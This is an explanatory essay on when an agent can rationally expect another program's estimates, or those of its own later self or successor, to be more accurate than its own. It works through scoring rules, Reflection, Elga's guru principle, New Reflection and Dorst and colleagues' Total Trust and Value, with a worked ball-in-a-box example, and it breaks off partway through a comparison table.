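# Believing that another program's estimates are more accurate than one's own

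## What the claim says and why it is hard to state

An agent can know a computer program's full code, be unable to work out what the program will output, and still expect the program's estimates to be more accurate than its own. Epistemologists study this belief as a kind of deference to an expert. Researchers on artificial agents study it because a reasoner may have to rely on a program more capable than itself, or on its own later self. The belief is hard to state as a condition on the agent's probabilities, and it is just as hard to say what could justify it. The question is still open. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile of a mentor in that AI safety training programme, lists among his research topics the question of when a learning program that represents human science and philosophy should trust another that represents progress in AI.

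In a familiar example, someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would play could play at least as well by making those moves.

A companion article, *Vingean uncertainty*, adds an imaginary second opponent, RandomBlue. At each turn, the human player writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The player therefore assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that the player missed something, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably as poor as the player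 thought. The player's confidence in Deep Blue comes from expecting its moves to lead to a win, whatever they turn out to be, rather than from the probabilities of the individual moves. Similarly, believing that another program's estimates are accurate means expecting them to be close to the truth, whatever they turn out to be.

### Knowing the code but not the output

A is the agent, B is the program, and B(X) is B's estimate of a quantity X. An estimate is the expected value that A or B assigns to a quantity. If X is a claim, worth 1 if true and 0 if false, the estimate of X is the probability that A or B assigns to the claim, also called a credence.

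Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box in which a ball enters through one chute, passes through an absurdly complicated mechanism, and comes out of one of two other chutes. A person may not know where the ball will come out because she does not know which mechanism is inside. Ordinary probability theory handles that uncertainty well. But she may also have the complete blueprint and still not know, because tracing the ball's path would take her a year. She then has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts she already has. A is in this position towards B because it has B's code, which determines B's output, but cannot run it in time.

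Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every consequence of whatever it supposes. *Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, uses the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) to show why the assumption can't simply be dropped. Credence 0.5 that the digit is odd seems right. But one of "odd" and "even" contradicts the laws of arithmetic, and everything follows from a contradiction, including that a bet on the digit pays a billion dollars. An agent that gave the false parity half its credence and followed all the consequences would pay absurd sums for the bet. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a limited reasoner should spread its credence over assignments of truth and falsehood that look consistent so far, and discard an assignment once it finds a contradiction. A could then treat both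 "B outputs 0.9" and "B outputs 0.1" as possible, although at least one of them is mathematically impossible.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head, so he is unsure only about which game it is. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about and therefore smaller than it, so she cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of the whole world. An agent that shares a world with a program larger than itself is in Emmy's position. A faster processor would not put it in Alexei's, because the agent would still be smaller than its world.

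### Why no known set of credences looks better than one's own

To say that B's estimates are "better", A needs a measure of error. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

Suppose A has credence p in X and considers some other definite number x. The error A expects from x is

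p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the error A expects from its own credence. A expects any other fixed estimate x to do worse by (x − p)². If A's credence is 0.5, it expects an error of 0.25 from that credence and 0.41 from a fixed estimate of either 0.9 or 0.1.

A measure with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines this as a rule under which the expected score, calculated using any given probability, is best for that probability alone. The same holds for a whole list of credences scored together. A will never find a published table of credences that it expects to score better than its own, however many it looks through.

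Some sensible-looking measures lack this property. If a credence is scored by its distance from the truth, without squaring, an agent with a credence of 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from its own credence but only 0.40 from a credence of 1, so it would think certainty more accurate than its own opinion. This measure can also score incoherent credences as more accurate than coherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example in which exactly one of three claims must be true. A credence of one third in each has a total error of 4/3 whichever claim is true, while a credence of 0 in all three has a total error of 1.

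Much therefore depends on strict propriety, for which the philosopher James Joyce has offered an argument. He reasons that any coherent set of credences could be the uniquely right response to some evidence, such as learning that those numbers are the objective chances. If a measure of accuracy led someone with those credences to expect a different set to do equally well, that person could reasonably switch, so the original credences would not be uniquely right. Alan Hájek objected that some coherent credences could not be chances. According to the encyclopedia's supplement, his objection may extend to credences about mathematics, to which chances do not seem to apply. This matters here because X is often a mathematical claim. Richard Pettigrew has replied on Joyce's behalf, and strict propriety remains the standard assumption, though it is disputed.

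### A belief about outputs that A has not seen

It follows that if A thinks B more accurate, its belief has to concern outputs it does not yet know.

Let X be the claim that the ball leaves the box by the top chute. A gives X credence 0.5. B traces the ball through a simplified model of the mechanism and outputs 0.9 if the simulated ball leaves at the top and 0.1 if it leaves at the bottom. A has no time to run B and thinks the two outputs equally likely. A also thinks B is calibrated, which here means that A's credence in X is 0.9 supposing B outputs 0.9, and 0.1 supposing B outputs 0.1. (The general principle that A should adopt B's credence on learning it is called Reflection.) A then has four cases to consider.

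| B outputs | X is | A's credence in this case | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | true | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | false | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | true | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | false | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Weighting B's errors by the credences gives an expected error of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for A's own estimate of 0.5. So A expects B to be much more accurate, even though it expects an error of 0.41 from either of B's two possible outputs taken as a fixed number. These expectations are consistent because B's output tends to be 0.9 when the ball comes out at the top and 0.1 when it does not, while a fixed number is the same in both cases.

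The general condition makes this explicit. Write E, Var and Cov for the mean, variance and covariance by A's own credences. The improvement A expects from using B's estimate in place of its own is

2 Cov(B(X), X) − Var(B(X)) − (E[B(X)] − p)².

If A already knows B's output, the covariance and the variance are both zero and what remains cannot be positive, which is the earlier result about fixed credences. If A thinks B is calibrated, the covariance equals the variance and the last term is zero, so the expected improvement is the variance of B's output, which is 0.16 in the example.

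Calibration alone does not make a source worth consulting. A's own estimate of 0.5 is also calibrated if half of all such boxes deliver at the top. *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point about chess. When Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, assigning 5% to each is guaranteed to be well calibrated but does not help predict which one it will play. B's advantage over A is spread, meaning that its estimates move away from 0.5, mostly in the right direction.

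A can expect B to be more accurate even if B is not calibrated. Suppose B is overconfident, so that A would move only to 0.75 on seeing B output 0.9, and only to 0.25 on seeing 0.1. B's expected error is then 0.21, which is still lower than A's 0.25. (The two would be equal if A moved only to 0.7 on seeing 0.9.) But once A has seen the 0.9 and moved to 0.75, it expects an error of about 0.19 for itself and 0.21 for B, so it now prefers its own estimate. The essay *Local Trust* describes a similar adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure. It can still be better to let her decide, provided that one has to choose whether to hand over the decision before hearing her credences. Even if B is calibrated, A no longer expects B to be more accurate after reading its output, because A adopts B's number and the two tie.

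If A is logically omniscient and B has no input that A lacks, then A knows B's exact output, because it follows from things A knows. A must then expect that number to be less accurate than its own credence, unless the two are equal. In the box example, omniscience would also tell A where the ball comes out, but the argument does not depend on that. It also applies to a claim about tomorrow's rain, if A and B have the same weather data.

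If B has a barometer that A cannot read, even an omniscient A can again believe that B's estimates are more accurate than its own. The same may be true if A does not know B's code and the people who wrote it knew something about X that A does not. In these cases of ordinary expertise, the expert has information that the other party lacks. The belief at issue here does not require such information, since B's only advantage may be computing that it has already done and A has not.

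### A has only its own estimates to judge by

Whether B is more accurate than A about the ball does not depend on what A thinks. It is a mathematical fact, because the blueprint determines where the ball emerges, the code determines B(X), and anyone with enough time could compute the squared difference. A's belief is an expectation about that fact, formed without the computation, so B can turn out less accurate than A expects, or more. If B outputs 0.9 and the ball drops out at the bottom, B has done far worse than A, but A's belief was not unreasonable, since it allowed a one-in-ten chance of such a miss. B may also be right nine times in ten while A, unaware of this, treats its output as noise. A will then expect an error of 0.41 from B and ignore it, which is proper by A's own standards.

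A cannot avoid using those standards. In the example it took B to be right about nine times in ten. That figure may come from B's record on other boxes, but A still has to judge that this box resembles those, and that judgement is another of A's estimates. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) described the difficulty in terms of inductive methods, which are rules for turning evidence into credences. Nobody can pick the most accurate method without already knowing the answers. The best one can do is pick the method with the highest estimated accuracy, and making that estimate requires an inductive method. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since a reader must decide which magazine to trust before using its rankings to choose one.

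Lewis called a method immodest if it estimates that it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thought immodesty gave little reason to trust a method. For example, a crystal-gazer who looks into her ball to learn whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees that it is, has an immodest method. But stable trust in a method requires immodesty, because anyone who trusts a method that rates a rival as more accurate should switch to the rival.

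How much requiring immodesty narrows the choice of method depends on the measure of accuracy. Lewis applied the requirement to a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap, which estimate how common each kind of thing is by adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, to the real ones. Under one of Carnap's measures of squared error, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. When all the objects in the sample are of one kind, that method has λ = 0. After a single object of some kind, it gives probability 1 to another object being of that kind, so no reasonable person would adopt it. Lewis's *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) reports Stephen Spielman's proposal that an estimate of accuracy should disregard circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. With that change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence. This avoids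 the absurd result, but immodesty then gives no help in choosing among the methods.

Lewis's argument about stable trust does not apply to A's belief in B until A has B's output. A modest method recommends a rival whose credences are already available, so anyone who trusts the method should switch to the rival at once. A does not yet have B's number, so it can only resolve to use it when it arrives. But A still depends on its own starting credences. If they do not already connect B's outputs with the truth, or B's record with its future performance, coherence alone will not supply the connection.

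### B may be unsure of itself

So far B has only estimated X, but a capable program may well also assess its own reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. She ought to become less sure that her judgement is sound, and somewhat less sure of the diagnosis. A colleague who relies on her must then decide how to treat a diagnosis from someone who is confident about the patient but doubts that her confidence is justified.

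Suppose A becomes certain that B's credences are the ones to adopt on every subject, but B's own credence in that claim is 0.8. If A adopts this credence too, A must drop from certainty to 0.8, even though that certainty was its reason for following B.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls sources that have doubts about themselves modest experts, and argues that the standard theories of deference fail for them. Principles like Reflection become inconsistent. The popular repairs avoid the inconsistency, but they allow A to count as deferring to a source that it regards as an anti-expert, one whose opinions tend to be wrong. Restricting deference to sources without self-doubt would not solve the problem, because it would exclude a doctor who recognizes that lack of sleep may affect her judgment and admit a crystal-gazer who has no doubts.

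### B may be A's later self, or may reason about A

People expect to know more next year than they do now, so their future opinions are a natural example of estimates they don't yet know but expect to be better than their present ones. But people don't always trust their later selves. Ulysses, for example, knew that his judgement would be worthless once he heard the Sirens.

An agent has much less room to doubt its present self. An anti-expert on a claim is someone who either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. If a consistent agent believes the claim and knows that it does, it cannot think that the claim is false or that it lacks the belief. The case where it does not believe the claim is similar. So a consistent agent with full knowledge of its own beliefs can never take itself to be an anti-expert. Milder doubts are ruled out too. For example, an agent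 that gives a claim a probability above 0.99 cannot also give a probability above 0.05 to being that confident and wrong. The Stanford entry treats this as a real difficulty, because evidence of unreliability ought to change the agent's mind, but the agent seems unable to coherently record the unreliability that would justify the change. Believing that a later self will be more accurate avoids the difficulty only because the later credences are not the present ones.

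Before a program rewrites itself or builds a successor, it has to believe that the new program's estimates will be more accurate than its own. Soares and Fallenstein observe that it cannot reach this belief by working out everything the successor would do, because then the successor would not be any smarter. It has to reason in general terms. The attractive argument is that the successor reasons as the original program does, and the original's reasoning is sound, so the successor's is sound too. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* is about how a self-modifying AI could hold the human-sounding belief that "things I believe are probably true". Löb's theorem is an obstacle when those beliefs are formal proofs. If a theory includes, for every sentence, the claim that the sentence is true if provable in the theory, then the theory proves every sentence, including false ones.

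A version of the problem also arises for probabilities. If sentences can describe B's estimates, a sentence can refer to B's estimate of that same sentence. Let L be the sentence "B's credence in L is below 0.5". Mathematical logic lets us construct such a sentence whenever B is a program. L is true if B outputs 0.3 and false if B outputs 0.7. No improvement to B's code can bring its squared error below 0.25, which it achieves by outputting exactly 0.5. B also cannot be calibrated on L, because anyone who learns that B's output is 0.3 should become certain that L is true, and anyone who learns that it is 0.7 should become certain that L is false. A separate agent with enough time to run B's code can easily get L right, but an agent cannot do this when B is the agent itself.

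## Matching the other program's probabilities

A natural way to write down trust in B is to require A's credences to follow B's. Let P be A's credence function, so that P(X | Y) is A's credence in X supposing that Y is true. Reflection is the condition that, for every claim X and every number p that A thinks B might output,

P(X | B(X) = p) = p.

A satisfied this condition about the ball in the box, because it thought B was calibrated.

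Under Reflection, A's present credence is the average of the outputs it thinks B might give, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If A thinks B is equally likely to output 0.7 or 0.9 for rain, A's own credence in rain must be 0.8. So A cannot satisfy Reflection and also expect B's output to be higher, on average, than its own credence.

Philosophers often state the condition for B's whole credence function at once. If b is one complete set of credences that B might have, Reflection becomes

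P(X | B is b) = b(X).

This implies the version for single outputs, because every b compatible with an output of p gives X a credence of p, and the average of these credences is also p.

### Chances, later selves and experts

In David Lewis's Principal Principle (1980), B is objective chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads should have credence 0.5 that it will. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) quotes the principle in full. The principle applies to a reasonable initial credence function together with any admissible evidence, meaning evidence that bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. The coin's shape is admissible, but news of how the coin landed is not.

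In Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle (1984), the probabilities to match are those of the agent's own later self. A person's credence in rain today, on the supposition that it will be 0.25 tomorrow, should be 0.25. Haim Gaifman (1988) introduced the word "expert" for a source that an agent treats this way. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) applies a variant of the term to a local weather forecaster. His credence in rain, given that hers is 0.6, is also 0.6, and he treats her credences in other claims about the weather the same way. A source is an expert in this sense because of the agent's attitude toward it, whatever its actual record.

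Van Fraassen defended his principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs sets out the bets in general form. For example, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow her credence in rain on Friday will be 0.9, but her credence in rain conditional on that is only 0.6. Today she sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if it rains on Friday, and the sale is void unless her credence tomorrow is 0.9. She also bets 15 cents at even odds that it will be 0.9. If it is, she buys the ticket back tomorrow for 90 cents, losing 30 cents on the ticket whether or not it rains and winning 15 on the side bet. If it is not, she loses only the side bet, so she is 15 cents poorer either way.

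This argument gives A no reason to match a separate program. The woman loses because she makes both today's bets and tomorrow's, whereas A is not guaranteed a loss if B pays 90 cents of its own money for the ticket. David Christensen thought the argument failed even for one's own later self, because a person whose beliefs differ between today and tomorrow is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs replies that planning and inference require some coherence over time, but agrees that violating Reflection is not incoherent. She thinks the Dutch book reveals self-doubt, which may be justified.

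She also proves that Reflection holds when A is certain that B started with A's credences and then updated them on a true piece of evidence from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities. Any evidence that would give B credence p in X would give A the same credence. A's credence in X, given that B's credence is p, is an average of these equal values, so it is also p. The evidence might be the result of a long calculation, provided that A had coherent credences about the result beforehand. But A must be sure that B is in effect A with more facts, and few agents can be sure of that even about their later selves.

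### When A knows something that B does not

Elga points out that someone who adopts a forecaster's number defers both to her information and to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. She may deserve deference on only one of these. A forecaster may have excellent data but be too drunk to interpret it, or she may reason perfectly but not know that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. If the second forecaster's credence in rain is 0.05, her listener should instead adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding.

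Elga calls a source that one treats in this second way a guru. Where E is everything that A knows and B does not, supposing that B's credence function is b, A treats B as a guru if

P(X | B is b) = b(X | E).

Suppose A has noticed that a lever in the box is stuck, but B's simplified model assumes that the lever moves. B outputs 0.1 for the top chute. Instead of 0.1, A should use the number B would output for a box with a stuck lever. To get that number, A has to run B again with the extra fact as an input or, if B doesn't accept such inputs, estimate what B would output.

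Elga uses the distinction to answer an objection about memory. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti expects to have forgotten the meal by some later date. He will still remember that he eats spaghetti on about 10% of evenings, so his later credence that he had it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection would require him to have a credence of 0.1 now, with the plate in front of him. Elga thinks a later opinion should still constrain the present one, so he rejects the response that Reflection doesn't apply when people expect to forget things. If the man treats his later self as a guru, he asks what that self would believe given everything he can now see at the table. That self would believe he is eating spaghetti. Someone who still has the intermediate results that a program discarded to save memory can treat the program in the same way.

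The matching rule needs a separate amendment for cases where someone loses track of the time. In Elga's example, a passenger is 50% confident that a train will come, and certain that if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. She has no watch. After 55 minutes she will think the hour may already have passed, and her confidence will drop to, say, 40%. She can foresee this drop, but it gives her no reason to be less confident now. She should instead match the credence her later self would have if told the time.

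Christensen's objection about impairment is more serious. He imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain to take it knows what her later credence will be, so Reflection would require her to be 99% confident now that she will be able to fly. Extra information would not help, since the drug would presumably distort her response to that too. Elga accepts that she should defer to her later self's judgement only in part, or not at all.

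### Deferring in part

Elga thinks complete deference is rare. He would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain that an adviser is perfect.

Partial deference raises the questions of how good the adviser's judgement is and how to use her opinion once one has rated it. Elga offers no general answer to the first. He compares it to asking when evidence supports a hypothesis, and thinks the answer depends on the subject. He answers the second with the equal weight view. When a person learns that an adviser disagrees with her, her credence that she is right should equal the probability she would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in such a disagreement.

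For example, suppose A expects that whenever it and B name different chutes, B will be right four times in five. If A then traces a ball to the top chute and B names the bottom one, A's credence in the top chute should be 0.2, however convincing its own tracing seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, A may still take into account the circumstances of the disagreement, including how much coffee each party has had and how absurd the other's answer looks, but not the reasoning that led to the disagreement.

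Elga argues for setting that reasoning aside with the example of two friends who watch a horse race and consider each other equally good judges. One thinks Horse A won and the other thinks Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably stay 70% confident that she was right, she would also have gained evidence that she is the better judge merely by disagreeing, which Elga finds absurd.

Critics object that a person with 99 equally able peers would have to give her own careful thinking a hundredth of the weight, and could do as well by taking a poll. Elga replies that disagreements are seldom isolated. If two people disagree about a whole subject, such as ethics, too little is left to judge either of them by once everything in dispute is set aside. But if B disagrees with A about nearly everything connected with X, A also has no independent basis for rating B, and so cannot use the equal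 weight view to decide how far to move.

### Why Reflection excludes self-doubt

The difficulties so far have come from A's doubts about B. B's doubts about itself cause a different problem, even if A has no doubts about B. The problem follows from applying Reflection to claims about B's own credences.

Let b be a credence function that A thinks B might have, and let X be the claim "B is b". A's credence in this claim, supposing that it is true, must be 1 by the laws of probability:

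P(B is b | B is b) = 1.

Reflection requires the same credence to equal b's:

P(B is b | B is b) = b(B is b).

So b(B is b) = 1. This holds for every function b that A thought possible, so A can satisfy Reflection only if it is certain that B is certain of its own credences. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, B has one of two possible credence functions, and its credence that it has the first is 0.7 if it does and 0.4 if it does not. If A learns that B has the first function, Reflection requires A to be only 70% confident that B has it, even though A has just learned that it does.

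*The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga, 2013) shows that using the version for single outputs doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose A thinks that B's credence in "B is b" might be 0.20 or 0.21. Reflection requires A to give "B is b" a positive credence in both cases. But the function b specifies B's credence in "B is b", so at most one of the two numbers is compatible with that claim, and A's credence should be zero in at least one of the cases.

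Lewis had already noticed the conflict for chance, and called it the Big Bad Bug. On a view he favoured, the whole pattern of events in the world's history, including future events, determines the chances. There is now a tiny chance that a vast number of tritium atoms will form and all decay within minutes. If that happened, the half-life of tritium would be far shorter than 12.26 years, and today's chances would have been different. Given today's actual chances, such a future is impossible, so it should get zero credence. But its chance today is above zero, and the Principal Principle requires the credence to equal that chance.

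Someone who deferred only to sources without self-doubt could not defer to the sleepless doctor, and even a flawless reasoner can have grounds for self-doubt. Elga describes a pilot whose credences are perfectly rational but who should still doubt that they are, because ground control has credibly warned him that his air will probably run low in oxygen.

Dorst and colleagues note that even without such a warning, a program with less than perfect introspection is already modest in the relevant sense. To be certain of its own credence function, B would need to know the number it assigns to every claim, including claims about those numbers. A program that answers questions one at a time has not computed its answers to questions it has not been asked. The source code is no more help to B than it was to A, because B would have to finish simulating its own run before that run ended. A completed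 table of credences with accurate entries about its own contents could satisfy the condition, but few useful programs take that form.

A could apply Reflection only to claims about one subject, as Elga did with the weather. This works for the ball in the box, as long as the claims don't include B's doubts about its own output. But Elga, crediting Rich Thomason, warns that such a restriction is at best approximate, because there is no limit to the kinds of evidence that can bear on the weather.

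B's modesty can also affect ordinary claims, as a case invented by Timothy Williamson shows. A clock has no numerals, and its minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. Elga discusses a person looking at it, but the viewer could also be a program B with a blurry camera. B divides its credence equally among the true minute and its two neighbours. (Elga leaves 1% for other times, which makes no difference here.) Let H be the claim that the clock shows 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18. B's credence in H is 1 if the hand is at 12:17, and two thirds if it is at 12:16 or 12:18. If A learns that B's credence in H is two thirds, A can work out that the hand is at 12:16 or 12:18, so H is certainly true. Under Reflection, however, A's credence in H should be two thirds. B cannot draw A's conclusion because it cannot read its own credences, and if it could, it would know the exact minute.

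### Telling B what its credences are

In 1994 Ned Hall and Lewis proposed a repair for the case of chance, and Elga extended it to rational credence. The general form, New Reflection, is

P(X | B is b) = b(X | B is b).

On learning B's credences, A adopts the credences B would have if B learned them too.

Hall's argument for New Reflection uses a panel of would-be experts named Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock. Suppose that Sherlock is the true expert and that many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow. Someone deferring to Sherlock about rain should use his credence given the umbrellas, since she is supposing that people will carry them. For the same reason, she should also use his credence given that he is the true expert, which he may not be sure of himself. New Reflection therefore treats B as a guru in Elga's sense, where A knows which credence function B has and B does not.

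This removes the contradiction. When X is "B is b", both sides of the equation are 1, even if B is unsure what its own probabilities are. It also gives the right answer about the clock. If B learned that its credences were centred on 12:18, it would know that the hand was at 12:18 and become certain of H.

But A can satisfy New Reflection and still think that B is reliably wrong. Dorst and colleagues show this with a source that has two possible credence functions, like two versions of a program. Let B be either the red version or the blue version, and let X be the claim that it is the red one. The red version's credence in X is 0.2 and the blue version's is 0.8, so each has a credence of only 0.2 in the truth about which version it is. A knows all this and has a credence of 0.5 in X. On the supposition that B has the red version's credences, both A and the red version are certain of X. On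 the supposition that B has the blue version's credences, both A and the blue version are certain that X is false. A therefore satisfies New Reflection perfectly.

Yet whichever version A has, B thinks it is probably the other one. B's squared error is 0.64 in both cases, compared with 0.25 for A. A regards B as an anti-expert, and no reasonable account of deference should count this as deferring to B. The same problem can arise for questions that aren't about B. If the manufacturer puts the red version only in boxes that deliver the ball at the top, and both A and B know this, B will think the ball is unlikely to come out of the top chute exactly when it is going to.

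New Reflection allows this because it constrains only A's opinion of a B that has learned its own credences. It places almost no limit on A's opinion of the numbers B actually outputs. Dorst and colleagues accept that New Reflection is necessary for deference to a modest expert but deny that it is sufficient. They concede that a source like this may be impossible when B is objective chance, but it is certainly possible when B is a fool. Total Trust, the principle they prefer, rules out this case.

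The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection to New Reflection, from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, that it presupposes too much self-knowledge when B stands for one's own rational credences. Programs face a practical version of this problem, because New Reflection applies when A learns B's entire credence function, and A will normally see only one output. To respond to that output, A would have to consider every function that could have produced it and work out what B would conclude on learning that it had that function. An agent that cannot predict B's answer to one question is unlikely to be able to do this.

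### Whether A can think itself an anti-expert

A can coherently have a low opinion of the red and blue program and still learn from its outputs. If B outputs 0.2, A knows that B is red. A's opinion of itself is more constrained, since a consistent agent that knows its own beliefs cannot take itself to be an anti-expert. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it does not track the truth very well, from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to give wrong answers. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are.

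If A knows its own credence p, the squared error it expects from that credence is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A can therefore expect a squared error of 0.64 from B but not from itself. Suppose A came to believe that X is false whenever its credence in X is above 0.5, and true whenever its credence is below 0.5. A would then have a reason to change any credence except 0.5, and at 0.5 it is not an anti-expert.

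In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) interprets Egan and Elga as claiming that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert. He disagrees, at least for agents like us, and describes cases in which real people become more rational by thinking they are anti-experts.

The limit of 0.25 also requires A to know its own credence, which a program may not. If the red version of B knows how the two versions work, it can be certain that its squared error about its own colour is 0.64, because both versions have that error. It is then certain that it is an anti-expert on the question, yet its credences are coherent. It will hold this opinion until it reads its own output of 0.2 and learns that it is red.

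## Letting the other program decide

The red and blue program satisfied New Reflection even though its credences always favoured the wrong colour. If B were offered an even bet on its own colour, it would bet on the wrong one every time, so A would do better to choose for itself. Dorst and colleagues use such choices as the test of deference. A defers to B if, for every decision A might face, A would rather have B choose than choose on its own present credences, a condition they call Value. Value assumes that B chooses according to A's payoffs, so that the two differ only in what they believe.

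Value is awkward to check, because it covers every possible decision. But it is equivalent to a condition on A's estimates, which Dorst and colleagues call Total Trust. With E for A's own expectation, as before, the condition is

E[X | B(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t that A thinks B's estimate might reach. If A learns that B expects at least 3 centimetres of rain, A must expect at least 3 centimetres too. Applying the formula to −X gives the mirror image: if A learns that B expects at most 3 centimetres, A must expect at most 3. It doesn't follow that A must expect exactly 3 on learning that B does. A might then settle on 2.8 or 3.5.

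This slack allows B to doubt itself. Suppose someone repairs the red and blue program so that the red version has credence 0.9 that it is red and the blue version has credence 0.2. A's own credence is 0.5. Reflection still fails, as it does for any B that doubts itself, but Total Trust holds. If A learns that B's credence in red is at least 0.9, A's credence in red rises to 1, which is more than the 0.9 that Total Trust requires. Both versions are closer to the truth than A is, so A should be willing to let B bet. In the original program, a credence of at least 0.8 in red meant that B was blue, so Total Trust failed.

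Under Reflection, A's credence had to equal the average output it expected from B. The two can now differ, as they do in the repaired program, where A's credence is 0.5 and the average is 0.55.

### Why trust and delegation coincide

In the proof of the equivalence, an option has a definite payoff in each possible case, and a decision is a choice from a finite set of options. B picks whichever option has the highest expected payoff according to B's own credences.

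Suppose Total Trust fails for some X, so that A expects only a from X on learning that B's estimate of X is at least t, where a is less than t. Now let B choose between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum s, where s is between a and t and above every estimate below t that B might give. B takes X exactly when its estimate is at least t. A expects only a in those cases, which is less than s, and B takes s in all other cases. So A expects less from letting B choose than from taking s every time.

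An overconfident program in the box example fails in this way. Let B output 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, as before, but let X have probability 0.8 when B outputs 0.9 and 0.2 when B outputs 0.1. Someone offers a ticket that costs 0.85 and pays 1 if the ball leaves by the top chute. B buys it whenever it outputs 0.9, and A expects each purchase to lose 0.05. Since B outputs 0.9 half the time, letting B decide loses 0.025 on average. A's own credence is 0.5, so it would have declined the ticket and lost nothing.

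The other half of the proof starts from Total Trust and shows that A can safely let B decide. The argument is short when there are only two options. Let D be the value of the first option minus the value of the second. B chooses the first option if its estimate of D is at least zero, and the second otherwise. By Total Trust, A expects D to be at least zero when B chooses the first option and at most zero when B chooses the second. A therefore has no reason to prefer either fixed option to B's choice.

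With more options, suppose that A expects some fixed option to beat B's choices. By Total Trust, at least one possible version of B must also expect this. Such a belief is coherent, because a modest B may not know which version it is, and so may not know what B will choose. Let t be the highest estimate of any option's advantage over B's choices, across all the versions of B that A considers possible, and let O be that option. Any version that gives this estimate must itself choose O, because if it preferred another option, it would estimate that option's advantage to be higher than t. So whenever B's estimate of O's advantage is at least t, B chooses O and the advantage is zero. On learning that B's estimate is at least t, A should then expect no advantage, which contradicts Total Trust because t is above zero. The full proof also has to deal with ties between options, which takes much more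 work.

It matters that Total Trust covers every quantity. Dorst had earlier proposed a condition restricted to B's credences in claims, including conditional credences, and conjectured that it was equivalent to Value. Husic and Fitelson used a computer to find a counterexample, in which a gamble pays 29 in one case and loses 3 in a second and 13 in a third. A's credences in the three cases are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so A expects to lose 0.26. Every possible version of B expects to gain at least 0.3 and takes the gamble. Yet A meets Dorst's earlier condition for every claim, so an agent can trust all of B's probabilities in that sense and still expect to lose by letting B decide whether to gamble.

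When B is A's own later self, Value also protects A from a kind of Dutch book. A bookmaker can guarantee that A loses by offering one set of options now and another later, each including the option not to bet, if and only if Value fails. This protection covers only options that the bookmaker fixes in advance, not bets whose price depends on the later self's credence.

### Why one measure of accuracy is not enough

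The overconfident program, B, has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for A. So A expects B to be considerably more accurate by the usual measure, but A still should not let B decide whether to buy the ticket.

The reason is that the Brier score averages over many bets. Imagine tickets on X at every price between 0 and 1, and an agent that buys each ticket priced below its credence. Once the truth is out, the agent regrets every losing ticket it bought and every winning ticket it declined, by the amount each mistake cost. If the agent's credence was x and the truth value is v, its mistakes are the tickets priced between x and v. Its total regret is

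∫ |v − t| w(t) dt, taken over prices t between x and v,

where w(t) is the weight given to price t. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. Other positive weights give other strictly proper measures, and Catrin Campbell-Moore has extended this way of building measures, due to Mark Schervish, from credences to estimates of any quantity.

A can now compare itself with the overconfident program at each price.

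| Price of ticket | A alone | B | Whose choice A expects to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | buys | buys | same choice |
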